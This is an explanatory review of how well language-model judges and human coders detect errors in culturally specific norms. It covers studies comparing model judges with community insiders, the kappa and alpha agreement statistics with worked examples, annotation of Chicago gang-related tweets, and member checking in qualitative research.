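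The Wikipedia check flagged many acceptable claims because Wikipedia has little on many everyday habits, while the search check accepted nearly everything because the web has something on almost any topic. For 2,122 sentences, search results supported a claim even though native speakers considered the passage wrong. One text correctly defined *han*, a Korean idea of collective sorrow, but presented it as a feeling about mourning the dead, when Koreans use it much more broadly.

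Checking a text against an established norm has a similar weakness. One response mentioned Korean bakeries that put black garlic in chocolate truffles and ice cream. It passed the check because black garlic in a dessert seems to fit a documented norm that garlic bread in Korea is often sweet. The Korean annotators rejected it because they knew of no such desserts. Of 210 responses the researchers checked this way, 98 passed, and those 98 still had about six confirmed errors each.

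Giving judges definitions and examples of each kind of error helped a little. Recall for Gemma 4, an open model, rose by 6.8 percentage points for thick errors and 4.5 for thin ones, but precision fell from 0.60 to 0.52, so F1 rose only from 0.43 to 0.44. With two Gemini models, recall for thick cultural errors rose by 10 to 12 points while overall F1 fell slightly. A list of thick errors is therefore useful when a person will review the flags, but it does little for a filter that runs unattended. When Gemma received examples of thin errors only, its recall fell for four of the five kinds of thick error.

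These results shouldn't be used to rank countries. Averaged over 14 models, F1 was lowest for texts about the United States and highest for Bengali texts about Bangladesh, but this gap probably reflects the kinds of errors in the texts more than how well models know each culture. The Bengali texts had many simple language mistakes, which are easy to find, while half of the American errors were thick. Judges recognised thick errors about Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh more often in English than in the local language, though the errors in the English texts may have been easier to recognise. Models built for Korea or Southeast Asia did no better than the strongest general models.

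The annotators were mostly young and came largely from universities, and 13 of the 14 Bangladeshis were men. Older readers or people from villages might have flagged different things. The researchers used a model to sort the errors into kinds, and its labels matched people's labels only moderately, about as well as people's labels matched each other's. The recall figures for particular kinds are therefore approximate, but thick errors were harder to detect than thin ones in all seven combinations of country and language.

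### The same judges in five communities

The same model can also do well in one community and badly in another. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026) used 199 short illustrated stories that seven models had written about living with type 2 diabetes among Hausa people in Nigeria, Kikuyu and Luo people in Kenya, the AmaXhosa in South Africa and the Xichangana community in Mozambique. Nineteen "culture representatives" from these communities scored each story about their own community from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted life there. Five model judges scored the same stories on the same scale.

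| Community | Representatives | Correlation with model judges | Judges' average score minus representatives' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo | 6 | 0.82 to 0.89 | −6 to +6 |
| Hausa | 3 | 0.67 to 0.80 | +1 to +7 |
| Kikuyu | 4 | 0.50 to 0.64 | −16 to −2 |
| Xichangana | 4 | 0.39 to 0.51 | +36 to +45 |
| AmaXhosa | 2 | 0.26 to 0.40 | −1 to +15 |

All five judges' scores put the Luo stories in much the same order as the representatives' scores did. The correlations were clearly lower for the Kikuyu stories, although both sets of stories took place in Kenya and were in English. Someone who tested a judge on Luo stories and then used it for another Kenyan community would have overestimated how well it agreed with that community's representatives.

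None of the AmaXhosa correlations was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. A weak relationship would have gone undetected, because with about 40 stories per community and so strict a threshold, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.47 to be significant. Having only two representatives also makes the human average less reliable. But those two agreed with each other about as well as the Luo representatives did, and at that level of agreement a perfect judge could still reach a correlation of about 0.87 with their average, far higher than the judges achieved.

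The judges' errors differed between the AmaXhosa and Xichangana stories. GPT-5.5's average score for the AmaXhosa stories matched the representatives' average exactly, but it couldn't reliably tell better stories from worse ones. For the Xichangana stories, the representatives' average was 24.5, which on the study's scale means weak or generic references to the culture, while the judges' averages were in the 60s, which means most of the details belong. A developer who used such a judge to filter stories, keeping those that scored above 50, would probably have kept most of the ones the community found inadequate. The low correlation matters less here because the representatives scored nearly all the stories within a few points of each other, so there was little order for a judge to reproduce.

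In focus groups, the representatives explained what had gone wrong, and Ochieng and colleagues sorted the explanations into eight mechanisms. In substitution, a story includes something from another community. Kikuyu, Luo and AmaXhosa representatives all found sadza, a Zimbabwean food, in stories about themselves. Hallucination covers invented customs. One story described *umxhentso*, a traditional Xhosa dance, as something to eat. One norm violation was a hat worn in a hospital, which a Xichangana representative described as disrespectful. Register conflation is the use of the wrong variety of a language. The Mozambican stories were in fluent Portuguese with Brazilian grammar. In forced insertion, a correct detail, such as a Kikuyu name, appears in a story with no other connection to the community. The other mechanisms are stereotyping, conflict between the text and the pictures, and omission.

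Stories that failed by omission contained nothing obviously false. An AmaXhosa representative described one as "a story anybody from any culture could narrate". As in *JuICE*, this kind of failure is difficult for a model to detect. The judges were instructed to quote each cultural detail they found, and a story with hardly any details gives them little to quote or object to. Checking details separately wouldn't solve the problem either, because a story can consist mostly of acceptable details and still not resemble anyone's life. Across the five communities, representatives said that 86% of the details they had highlighted in the text fit their community.

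The study is small, and the stories all concern diabetes, where food, clinics and family duties are unusually prominent. The Xichangana stories were also in a different language from the rest, so the large overestimate may reflect Mozambican Portuguese as much as Xichangana customs. The researchers could have separated the effects of language and culture by testing the same judges on English versions of the stories.

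### Predicting the average American

The strongest evidence in favour of models comes from *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers combined 37 ordinary behaviours, such as eating, singing and flirting, with 15 places or occasions, such as a bus, a church and a job interview, to make 555 situations. The 555 participants, all from the United States, each rated 50 situations from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Every situation received about 40 ratings.

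OpenAI's GPT-4.5 then estimated the average rating for each situation. Its estimates were off by 0.68 points on average and explained 89% of the variation between situations. By the same measure of error, no participant's own ratings came as close to the averages. Participants had to answer in whole numbers, and when the researchers rounded GPT-4.5's estimates to match, it still beat 553 of the 555. In a repeat with newer models and rounded estimates, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 96.0%.

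From what they had learned in training, the models estimated hundreds of averages for how Americans feel about behaviour such as whistling in a lift. This is impressive because nobody publishes a table of such figures. A self-check that asked about this kind of behaviour in the United States would start from good information.

The models estimated the average rating, while the participants gave their own ratings. Suppose half of a group would rate reading in class at 9 and the other half at 5, and everyone knows this. The average is 7. A model that answers 7 has no error, while every member of the group is off by two points despite knowing the average. Strimling and colleagues argue that comparing the two is still fair because people who rate appropriateness are largely reporting what they think the shared standard is. That is partly true, but personal taste and luck also affect each rating.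 The researchers suggest that future studies also ask people to predict the average, which would show how much of the models' advantage comes from the difference in tasks.

The models were accurate on average but made some large errors, and they tended to err in the same direction on the same situations, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.60 between their errors. Participants gave reading in church an average of 6.4, while GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 estimated 2.4. The researchers think the models took this to mean reading a book during the service, while participants thought of hymns and scripture. All four models also rated mumbling at the cinema two to three points too low, perhaps because mumbling is usually a fault but is the considerate way to talk during a film. They all rated kissing at the cinema too high. It is common in fiction, but people sitting nearby might not like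 it.

The researchers acknowledge that these explanations are guesses, but they describe thick errors, where the behaviour means something different in that place. Some errors did disappear in newer models. GPT-4.5 was 4.7 points too low on waving to a friend in one's own room, but Claude Sonnet 4 was almost exactly right.

The ratings also measure only how appropriate people find a behaviour, so they leave most of the claims in an extracted norm untested.

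### Other countries and other raters

The American result doesn't fully carry over to the rest of the world. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) tested models against the Global Study of Everyday Norms, in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 15 behaviours in each of 10 situations. The models underestimated how much societies differ and got some of the differences wrong.

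A model can understate the difference between two cultures and still seem accurate. Suppose people in one society rate a behaviour at 8 and people in another rate it at 4. A model that estimates 7 and 5 is only one point off each time, but it has halved the difference between them. That difference is usually what matters to anyone collecting the norms of a particular culture. A model with this tendency would also be poor at judging whether a norm is specific to one country or shared with its neighbour.

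A model's agreement with people also depends on which people the researcher asks. For *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) chose images and questions that Americans and Chinese people were likely to judge differently. For example, Americans tend to associate convenience-store food with poor quality, while people in mainland China see it as fresh and reliable. Five American and five Chinese annotators, all familiar with both cultures, rated 626 images from 1 to 5. Ratings were fairly consistent within each group, but the correlation between the two groups' average ratings was −0.12, so one group's ratings were almost no help in predicting the other's. Both groups could easily tell which culture an image came from.

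Six models rated the same images. On images of China, their ratings differed from the Chinese annotators' by 0.94 points and from the Americans' by 1.83. Lee and colleagues explain the closer match with the Chinese annotators by the models' leniency, since the models rarely gave a 1 or a 2. Even on the images that Americans rated lowest, at most a quarter of any model's ratings were that low. The Chinese annotators usually gave the disputed Chinese images higher ratings than the Americans did, so a lenient model would match them better even if it knew nothing about China.

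Leniency doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Telling the models to answer as an American or a Chinese person made them use more of the scale, but on Chinese images most of them stayed closer to the Chinese ratings in either role. The three models from Chinese companies matched Chinese annotators about a tenth of a point better than the three American models did. Showing models sample ratings from one group didn't remove the tilt toward Chinese ratings either. Leniency could explain part of the Xichangana result, where the judges gave passing scores to stories that the community rated poorly, but not the Kikuyu result, where two of the judges were about 15 points too harsh.

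### When does a model's judgment track insiders?

Models agree most closely with insiders about typical opinion on simple, public behaviour in a society that people write about a great deal. The American ratings meet all of these conditions. A model's judgment is also more useful when the possible mistake is visible in the sentence, such as a wrong ingredient or a food from the wrong country, and least useful when the mistake is an omission.

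The model also needs the evidence that insiders would use. *VideoNorms* tested a smaller open model on whether characters had kept or broken a norm, giving it only the transcript, only the video, or both. On the American clips, its F1 was 69% with the transcript alone and 56% with the video alone. On the Chinese clips, it was 43% with the transcript alone, 62% with the video alone, and 56% with both. Poor transcription of Mandarin may be one reason the transcript helped less on the Chinese clips, and the researchers also suggest that Chinese speakers convey more through gesture and expression. A system that reads only dialogue, as NormSage does, could therefore be adequate for *Friends* and much worse for *Home with Kids*.

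Translation is an easy way to detect some disagreements between models and insiders. If a model judge changes its verdict when the same text appears in another language, it can't be matching insiders in both, though a stable verdict could still be wrong. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six model judges rate the same chatbot responses in six languages. The verdicts were least stable on cultural sensitivity, one of six criteria.

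The only good evidence of how well a judge will do for a particular community is a comparison with that community's own members. The Luo and Kikuyu results show that country and language are poor guides. The comparison also has to test what the judge will be used for. A judge that ranks items correctly but scores them all too high can still help people decide what to review first, though it would be a bad filter. GPT-5.5's scores for the AmaXhosa stories had the right average but the wrong order, so they are of little use for either task.

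By these standards, a model could probably estimate how appropriate people in India, on average, find it for a host to offer food again after a guest declines. It would be much less likely to detect a missing exception to the norm or a misread "no".

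## What does agreement between coders prove?

One person's opinion of a norm may be careless or eccentric, so researchers usually ask at least two people and measure how often they agree. Qualitative researchers, who study material such as interviews and field notes, use the same method but disagree about what it shows. High agreement is good evidence that people are applying a label consistently, but they may all lack the knowledge to apply it correctly.

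### From codebook to kappa

The method starts with a codebook, which lists and defines the labels, or codes. A codebook for extracted norms might define "correct" as meaning that most adults in the named country would recognise the rule. Two or more coders then label the same items independently. According to *Achieving Reliability*, a textbook chapter on coding, the researcher next calculates how often the coders agree, reviews the items they disagree on, revises the coding scheme and repeats the process until agreement is adequate.

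The coders also need to be independent of any shared suggestion, unlike the *VideoNorms* annotators, who all edited the same machine-written sentences.

A plain percentage of agreement is misleading because coders who labelled items at random would sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (Po − Pe) ÷ (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed share of items on which two coders agree. Pe is the share on which they would agree by chance if each coder used each label as often as they actually did but assigned the labels at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level, and negative for agreement below it.

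Krippendorff's alpha makes the same kind of correction but covers more situations. It compares the disagreement that coders show with the disagreement that chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

It works with any number of coders, even when some skip items. It can also treat some disagreements as worse than others, which suits norms rated from 1 to 5, where a 1 and a 5 are further apart than a 4 and a 5.

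Free-marginal kappa uses Cohen's formula but ignores how often the coders used each label. It sets Pe to 1 divided by the number of labels, so with two labels Pe is always 0.5. The marginals are the coders' totals for each label, and they are called free because the coders could give each label to as many items as they chose.

Researchers often interpret the result using Landis and Koch's 1977 scale, on which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte point out in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research* (2019) that Landis and Koch themselves called these divisions "clearly arbitrary". Krippendorff was stricter, asking for an alpha of at least 0.800, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions. The annotators who matched norms to cultures for NormSage reached 0.61, which is "substantial" on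 Landis and Koch's scale but below Krippendorff's minimum for even tentative conclusions.

### Ninety-two agreements in a hundred

Suppose two coders judge 100 extracted norms.

| | Coder B: correct | Coder B: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: correct | 90 | 4 |
| Coder A: incorrect | 4 | 2 |

The two coders agree on 92 of the 100 norms, so observed agreement (Po) is 0.92. Each coder says "correct" 94% of the time. By chance they would both say "correct" for 0.94 × 0.94, or 88.36% of the norms, and both say "incorrect" for 0.06 × 0.06, or 0.36%. Expected chance agreement (Pe) is therefore 0.8872, and Cohen's kappa is 0.0328 ÷ 0.1128, or 0.29. Krippendorff's alpha is also 0.29. Free-marginal kappa sets chance agreement at 0.5 for two categories, which gives (0.92 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or 0.84. On Landis and Koch's scale, 0.29 is "fair" and 0.84 is "almost perfect", although both values come from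 the same 100 pairs of judgments.

The gap arises because nearly all the norms received the same label, which statisticians call the prevalence problem. When each coder says "correct" 94% of the time, chance produces so much agreement that the coders can do only slightly better. If the 92 agreements had been 46 "correct" and 46 "incorrect", with the other eight still split evenly, Cohen's kappa would also have been 0.84.

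Some researchers prefer the free-marginal version here because Cohen's kappa seems to give coders a lower score when the collection is good. Cohen's kappa is also unstable when one label is rare. It would have risen from 0.29 to 0.54 if both coders had rejected two of the norms they disagreed on.

However, a coder who does no work can get a high free-marginal kappa. Someone who approved all 100 norms without reading them would agree with Coder A on 94, two more than Coder B did. The free-marginal kappa would be 0.88, while Cohen's kappa would be exactly 0. The low Cohen's kappa of 0.29 for Coders A and B also reflects a real weakness. They rejected ten norms between them but agreed on only two of those, and the main purpose of the check is to find wrong norms.

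Norm collections are especially prone to this problem. The model's self-check removes many norms that look wrong before the human coders see any, so the coders mark most of the rest "correct". Agreement of 92%, or a free-marginal kappa of 0.84, is then very weak evidence that they would recognise a misreading. The full table of judgments has only four cells and is more informative than any of the statistics.

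Cohen's kappa is undefined when both coders give every item the same label. This happened in *Can LLMs Express Personality Across Cultures?* (Dey, Khanter and colleagues, 2025), which introduced CulturalPersonas, a collection of personality questions set in six countries. Dey and colleagues had GPT-4o draw ten norms for each country from academic articles. Two students born and raised in each country then labelled its norms as culturally representative or not. In some countries both students accepted all ten, so observed agreement (Po) and chance agreement (Pe) were both 1 and the formula divided zero by zero. Dey and colleagues instead reported plain agreement rates, which were at least 0.9 in every country.

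The students were insiders, and the norms may all have been sound. But two students willing to approve anything would have produced the same result. Adding a few false norms to each list would have helped distinguish these cases and made it possible to calculate kappa.

### When both coders miss the same thing

A better statistic can't reveal a mistake that all the coders share. Suppose two outsiders each reject the same 10 norms out of 100 and approve the rest. Their kappa is 1, even if members of the culture would have rejected 10 different norms. In that case, the kappa between either outsider and the members would be −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

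Desmond Patton, a social work researcher, and colleagues at Columbia University compared outsiders with insiders directly in *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, 2019). They studied 1,851 tweets with images from 173 users in a network of gang-involved young people in Chicago. Annotators decided whether each tweet expressed aggression, loss or substance use. The larger project aimed to build software that could help outreach workers prevent violence.

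A local violence prevention organisation had recommended two of the annotators, a community member and an outreach worker, both Black Chicagoans in their twenties. The researchers treated them as experts and deliberately gave them no definitions of the three labels. The other two were social work students, one Black and one White, who had worked with young people. The students were much better prepared than a typical crowd worker, because they had learned about local history and gang rivalries, spent a week observing 20 of the Twitter accounts, and had 100 practice annotations reviewed.

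The two pairs differed most on aggression. The published percentages imply the kappas in the last two rows.

| Labels for aggression | Students | Community experts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tweets each annotator labelled | 2.9% and 4.8% | 13.4% and 20.3% |
| Agreement within the pair | 94.3% | 86.6% |
| Free-marginal kappa | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.23 | 0.53 |

The students' higher agreement doesn't show that they were better annotators than the experts. They scored higher on plain agreement and free-marginal kappa mainly because they rarely saw any aggression. Both students saw it in only about 1% of the tweets, while both experts saw it in about 10%. Of the tweets that at least one expert labelled as aggression, the students between them labelled only about a quarter.

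The researchers would have seen from Cohen's kappa that something was wrong with the students' labels, but not what the main cause was. The students disagreed on about 37% of tweets that showed a handgun, compared with 5.7% of all tweets. Hand gestures appeared in 572 tweets, nearly a third of the collection, yet the students were no more likely to disagree about those tweets or to see aggression in them.

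The experts knew that some of these gestures were gang signs. "Throwing up" a gang's sign shows affiliation, while "throwing down" the sign shows disrespect. When a tweet included a hand gesture, the students and experts disagreed about aggression 42% of the time, compared with 19% overall. Ten students who didn't recognise the signs would have agreed about them as well as two did. Patton and colleagues concluded that adding more non-experts would probably not have revealed the importance of gestures.

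#### What the students couldn't see

In interviews, the experts explained other details they had recognised. One labelled a tweet as loss because it showed a handmade card of the kind people send from prison. Both recognised a drawing of several faces as portraits of local rappers who had been killed. They also suggested that the people queuing outside a house in another picture were there to buy drugs.

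For *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion*, an earlier paper from the project, Frey, Patton and colleagues (2018) hired two young men who had left gangs to interpret 185 tweets. The young men recognised lyrics by the Chicago rapper Lil Durk in one tweet from the project's collection, where the writer denied killing somebody's friend. The tweet had looked like part of a dispute over a real death. In another, the writer seemed to be smoking marijuana and mourning a friend, but the tweet was also a boast and an insult, because the writer called the marijuana "Jay", the name of a rival whom the writer had allegedly killed. The clapping-hands emoji could mean shooting someone.

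An outsider could therefore mistake a song for a threat and miss a real threat in a remark about marijuana. A second student with the same background might make the same errors. *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention* (Blandfort, Patton and colleagues, 2018) reports that the team's computer scientists also lacked context. They were puzzled by pictures of people holding handguns by an extended ammunition clip until they learned that the clip was a status symbol.

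The experts' labels aren't always correct, and the experts admitted to sometimes choosing the wrong one by accident. Patton and colleagues also suggest that the experts may have been quick to label aggression because a missed threat could get someone they knew killed, while the students may have held back to avoid stereotyping young Black people. Part of the gap may reflect these different thresholds, especially since the experts had no common definition. But a different threshold wouldn't explain how the experts recognised a prison card or a dead rapper's face.

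The students did much better on loss. Their labels correlated at 0.82 with each other and 0.84 with the experts' labels, while the experts' labels correlated at only 0.66 with each other. For this label, the trained outsiders agreed closely with each other and their reading was close to the insiders'. The researchers could only know this because they had the insiders' labels for comparison.

#### Why adjudication may not help

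Projects often resolve disagreements by majority vote, which can discard what a minority of insiders know. In the Chicago collection, at least one annotator saw aggression in 457 tweets, but a majority did in only 185. If both experts saw aggression and neither student did, the tie left the tweet without a majority. For loss, where experts and students had similar views, a majority saw it in 308 of the 397 tweets that at least one annotator had labeled.

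Asking an insider to settle disagreements is better, but it can still miss errors that the annotators share. *Detecting Gang-Involved Escalation on Social Media Using Context* (2018) used a related collection of Chicago tweets. Social work researchers labelled 3,000 of them in pairs and reached a kappa of 0.94 on aggression before local youths helped to settle the disagreements. The researchers had studied these gangs and could ask local young people about slang, so their labels may well have been good. But with a kappa that high, there can have been few disagreements to settle, and a tweet that both annotators misread in the same way wouldn't have been among them.

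Frey and colleagues partly solved this problem by having their community experts continue to label a random sample of tweets, in addition to resolving the students' disagreements. A random sample includes tweets on which outsiders agree, so it can reveal the mistakes they share.

### The dispute among qualitative researchers

Qualitative researchers had argued about agreement statistics long before anyone used a language model to extract norms. O'Connor and Joffe (2020), in *Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research*, defend the statistics as a way to make analysis more systematic and easier to communicate. They argue mainly that if people working separately reach the same interpretation, it probably doesn't come from one researcher's imagination, and readers who coded the material themselves would probably reach it too.

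The psychologist Daniel Lakens (2026), in *On the reliability and reproducibility of qualitative research*, complains about studies whose authors clearly wanted a particular result, and says that it is easy to tell the story you want if you reject the idea of reliability. Independent coders make this harder, because a researcher who expects to find that some culture is obsessed with honour, for instance, would need a second person who sees honour in the same passages.

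Lakens also describes several tests of whether separate analysts converge. In one from 1997, Armstrong and colleagues gave six researchers the same focus group transcript. They found much the same themes but organised and interpreted them differently. Armstrong and colleagues took this as a sign of how subjective analysis is. Lakens thinks the differences were mostly in the level of detail, which better instructions could fix. This seems reasonable for general themes, but the detail often matters most for norms. Two analysts could both find a theme of hospitality but disagree about whether a host should offer food again after a refusal.

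The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke are the best-known critics of these statistics. In *One size fits all?* (2020), they distinguish three kinds of thematic analysis, a family of methods for finding patterns of meaning in qualitative material. "Coding reliability" approaches use a fixed codebook and measure agreement. "Codebook" approaches use a structured list of codes but usually don't measure agreement. In the "reflexive" approach, which Braun and Clarke developed, codes change as the researcher works, and the researcher's background is a resource for interpretation. They argue that demanding proof of coding reliability from reflexive work is "illogical, incoherent and ultimately meaningless", because the demand assumes that there is one accurate way to code the material.

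This objection has limited force against checking norms, because some of the claims in an extracted norm about what people do and expect are true or false. If hosts in a region never repeat an offer of food, a norm that hosts there repeat offers is wrong, however reflective its author was. The objection matters more for claims about meaning, such as whether a guest's "no" was a refusal, since a good reading may require experience that the second coder lacks.

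Braun and Clarke have a stronger argument that doesn't depend on their view of truth. In the University of Auckland's *Answers to frequently asked questions about thematic analysis*, they say that a high score can show that two researchers were trained to code the same way, without showing that their coding is accurate. They add that codebooks often lead to superficial codes, because several people must be able to apply the codes consistently. A team could raise its kappa by dropping every question that requires local knowledge. Coders would agree very closely on whether a sentence mentions food, but their answers wouldn't help anyone decide whether the norm is true.

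The standard procedure makes this more likely, since researchers revise the codebook until the coders agree. Lakens views such revisions more favourably, citing a 1998 paper by MacQueen and colleagues that treats disagreement as a sign of an ambiguous code. Both views can be right, depending on the revision. Specifying whether "family" includes cousins removes an ambiguity, but telling coders to treat every raised hand as a greeting would make them agree on the wrong code whenever the gesture meant something else.

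Agreement reached through discussion can be read in the same two ways. In a 2013 study by Campbell and colleagues, which Lakens also cites, coders of long interviews averaged 54% agreement even with a detailed codebook, and 96% after they discussed their differences. The discussion may have corrected slips, or the less confident coder may have given way. Researchers can't tell which happened from the 96% figure, so they should also report agreement from before the discussion.

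Agreement within one team is also weak evidence that another team would agree. Halpin (2024), in *Inter-coder agreement in qualitative coding*, warns that statistics showing only that one team was consistent risk creating an "illusion of rigor". Makel and colleagues (2025) had two teams separately analyse education researchers' answers about questionable research practices, and both found broadly similar themes. This is a harder test than comparing two members of one team. But Makel and colleagues limit their conclusion to teams "with similar positionality", meaning similar backgrounds and viewpoints. Such teams could agree and still miss something, as the students in Chicago show.

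#### When the statistics are worth reporting

McDonald and colleagues argue that whether to report an agreement statistic depends on the purpose of the research. They reviewed papers from 2016 to 2018 at two major conferences on how people use computers, and found that only about one in nine qualitative papers reported one. They recommend these statistics when several coders divide a large collection between them, when coders apply predefined labels, or when a paper reports how often each label occurred. The more interpretation a predefined label requires, the more important it may be to check that coders apply it the same way.

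Agreement statistics make less sense when one ethnographer has spent years in a community, because nobody else has the experience to code the field notes independently. They are also unsuitable when participants interpret their own material, or when codes are only a step towards a theory. McDonald and colleagues add that requiring agreement can do harm if it excludes marginalised people's perspectives. For example, if two outside coders outvote a third who belongs to the community, the final labels may be worse even though they look tidier.

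Norm collections need both approaches. Agreement statistics were designed for tasks like sorting 20,000 norms into topics such as food, greetings and funerals, where coders need only apply the definitions consistently. Deciding whether hosts in Gujarat really offer food twice is closer to the ethnographer's work. A low kappa on that question is still useful because it may reveal a vague norm or a difference between regions, but a high kappa is useful only if there is separate reason to think the coders know about Gujarat.

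### Models as coders

Researchers now also use models as coders and calculate how well they agree with people. One model can apply a codebook to thousands of items, so a large collection doesn't have to be divided among many coders. If the model agrees closely with human coders on a sample, researchers often let it label the rest.

Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, used this method to study norms in five Reddit communities for people recovering from opioid use. They wanted to know whether GPT-4's replies to people seeking support would follow the communities' norms. Some norms were in the communities' written rules. To find the unwritten ones, two graduate students with experience in clinical substance-use research examined 50 posts. For each post, they compared an upvoted comment with a low-scoring one and inferred a norm that might explain the difference.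 A third coder, an expert on such communities, reviewed the norms, and the three met to agree on a list. The researchers added more norms from 61 academic articles.

The researchers then used Llama 3, a model from Meta, to judge whether each GPT-4 reply followed each norm. They chose a different company's model to reduce bias and had people validate its judgments. According to those judgments, 85% of the replies avoided overloading the reader with information and 60% offered reassurance, but 35% broke the norm against telling people what to do.

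The votes are an advantage over most norm collections because they record what the community preferred, but they don't record why. A comment might score well because it is reassuring, because it is funny or because its author is well known there, and the coders had to work out the reason. If Llama agrees with people who apply the finished list, this shows that it can apply the list as they do. An agreement score between Llama and the validators can't show whether community members would recognise the norms on the list.

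The expert review in the same study also found that a reply could follow a norm and still be unhelpful, for instance by validating someone in distress too much. Yes-or-no labels don't capture this problem, because two coders, or a coder and a model, could both correctly mark such a reply as following the norm.

The Chicago figures show how far a score based on outsiders' labels could mislead. A model that perfectly reproduced the students' combined labels for aggression, counting a tweet if either student had labelled it aggressive, would have a kappa of 1 with the students but only about 0.30 with the experts' combined labels. A paper that reported the first figure could describe the model as matching human judgment perfectly, yet software that relied on the model would miss about three quarters of the tweets in which an expert saw aggression.

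Models may also agree more easily with outsiders than with insiders, as Wang and colleagues often found for accounts of what it is like to belong to a group. If the same is true of norms, replacing community members with crowd workers would raise the model's score but make the test worse.

A model's kappa with insiders also needs to be compared with the insiders' kappa with each other, because insiders disagree too. The two Chicago experts had a kappa of 0.53 on aggression, so a model that reached 0.50 with each of them would be doing about as well as another expert. The same 0.50 would be low for a label on which insiders reached 0.90. Readers could see whose judgment the model has reproduced if researchers reported how well insiders agree with each other, how well outsiders agree with insiders, and how well the model agrees with each group.

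## Does returning the findings to community members correct them?

Outsiders can agree perfectly and still misread a community, so many qualitative researchers also ask the community. In member checking, they return their data or interpretations to the people they describe, who can confirm, correct or reject them. Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba recommended the practice in *Naturalistic Inquiry* (1985). *Reconceptualizing the Member Check Interview* (Koelsch, 2013) quotes their description of a stage at which the researcher submits a provisional report to "the scrutiny of the persons who provided information". Lincoln and Guba considered member checking the "most crucial technique for establishing credibility", but according to *The Dual Meaning of Trustworthiness* (Lane and Bourdo, 2026), most books on qualitative methods mention it only in passing, if at all.

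### Transcripts, interpretations and group discussions

The simplest way to return material to participants is to send them the transcripts of their interviews. Hagens, Dobrow and Chafe (2009), in *Interviewee Transcript Review*, tracked every change participants made to their transcripts in a study with 51 interviews of senior people in Canadian health care. The reviews added little to the transcripts' accuracy. In *Digital Health Needs of Women With Postpartum Depression*, researchers offered transcripts to 31 participants. Seven accepted, and four of them made small changes, such as clarifying unintelligible words, but the changes did not affect the analysis.

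A correct transcript also doesn't show that the researcher understood it (Birt, Scott and colleagues, 2016, *Member checking*). Checking the transcript would be almost useless for a norm extracted from a television script, because people rarely doubt what the characters said.

Researchers can instead return their interpretations. Koelsch interviewed five first-year university students about confusing or unwanted sexual experiences and wrote an account for each woman. She met each woman again and asked whether the account was accurate, whether it treated her fairly and respectfully, and whether she objected to any of the interpretations. A second interview lets the researcher follow up on vague answers, but Birt and colleagues warn that participants may find it hard to disagree with a researcher in person.

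Group discussion, the third form, helps with checking norms because members can remind each other of exceptions and argue about what people really expect. But a group can also silence the one person who disagrees, and the groups are often tiny. For *We are champions*, a study of cancer support groups, the researchers discussed their manuscript with two survivors, who approved it without changes.

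### Five steps with melanoma patients

Birt and colleagues developed Synthesised Member Checking, which gives participants the findings from the whole group along with some of the quotations behind them. They used it in a study of how people notice a melanoma, a serious skin cancer, and decide to see a doctor. They had interviewed 63 patients within ten weeks of diagnosis.

1. They wrote a four-page report in plain language. Each page summarised one theme, illustrated it with anonymous quotations and left space for comments.
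2. They asked specialist nurses whether each patient was well enough to receive it. This ruled out 13 people: two had died, seven were too ill and four had no reliable address.
3. They posted the report to the other 50 with a stamped envelope. The letter explained that the results were not final and asked whether they matched the patient's experience and whether anything should change.
4. They recorded who replied. Of the 50, 28 returned the report: 16 with substantial comments, eight with brief ones and four with none.
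5. They coded the comments in the same way as the interviews and looked for any that contradicted the findings.

Hardly any patients corrected the findings. A couple rejected two of the statements, and the researchers decided they didn't need to reanalyse anything. The check was more useful for adding information. Health professionals had initially reassured eleven of the patients about their skin, so the researchers used the report to ask what advice would have helped them keep watching a mole. Some wanted leaflets or websites, while others said they wouldn't have looked for more information, which suggested that doctors and nurses need to give the advice themselves.

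Birt and colleagues report the procedure in unusual detail, so its limits are clear. Only 44% of the original 63 patients replied, and only a quarter wrote substantial comments. Patients who had died or become too ill to take part may have experienced delay differently from those who answered.

Some of the statements were also very hard to reject. For example, the researchers asked patients whether they agreed that people "sometimes" seem to consider a skin change too minor for a visit to the doctor, which would be true even if only a few people thought this. One patient answered "not in my case", which is compatible with the statement. Another answered no but said that the rushed atmosphere at the surgery was a deterrent, which the researchers took as support for a different finding, about the effect of health services. Researchers checking an extracted norm would have the same problem if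 they asked informants whether Indian hosts "sometimes" offer food again.

### How often do members change the findings?

In 2017, David Thomas, a health researcher at the University of Auckland, reviewed the literature on member checks and found little evidence that they had improved research findings. He thought they were unlikely to be relevant to research that develops theories or generalises, but more useful for other purposes, such as getting people's approval for quotations when the researcher can't guarantee anonymity.

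It is hard to say how often member checks change anything, partly because published studies often don't describe their methods or outcomes (Schafer and Phillippi 2025, *Updating and Advancing Member-Checking Methods*). When researchers do give figures, participants usually approve the findings. For *A snapshot on a journey from frustration to readiness*, a study of technology in Irish public health, the researchers sent eight participants their own quotations and the interpretation of them. Five confirmed the interpretation and three didn't reply. In *Giving an account of patients' experience*, which used Birt and colleagues' method with arthritis patients, everyone agreed with a one-page summary.

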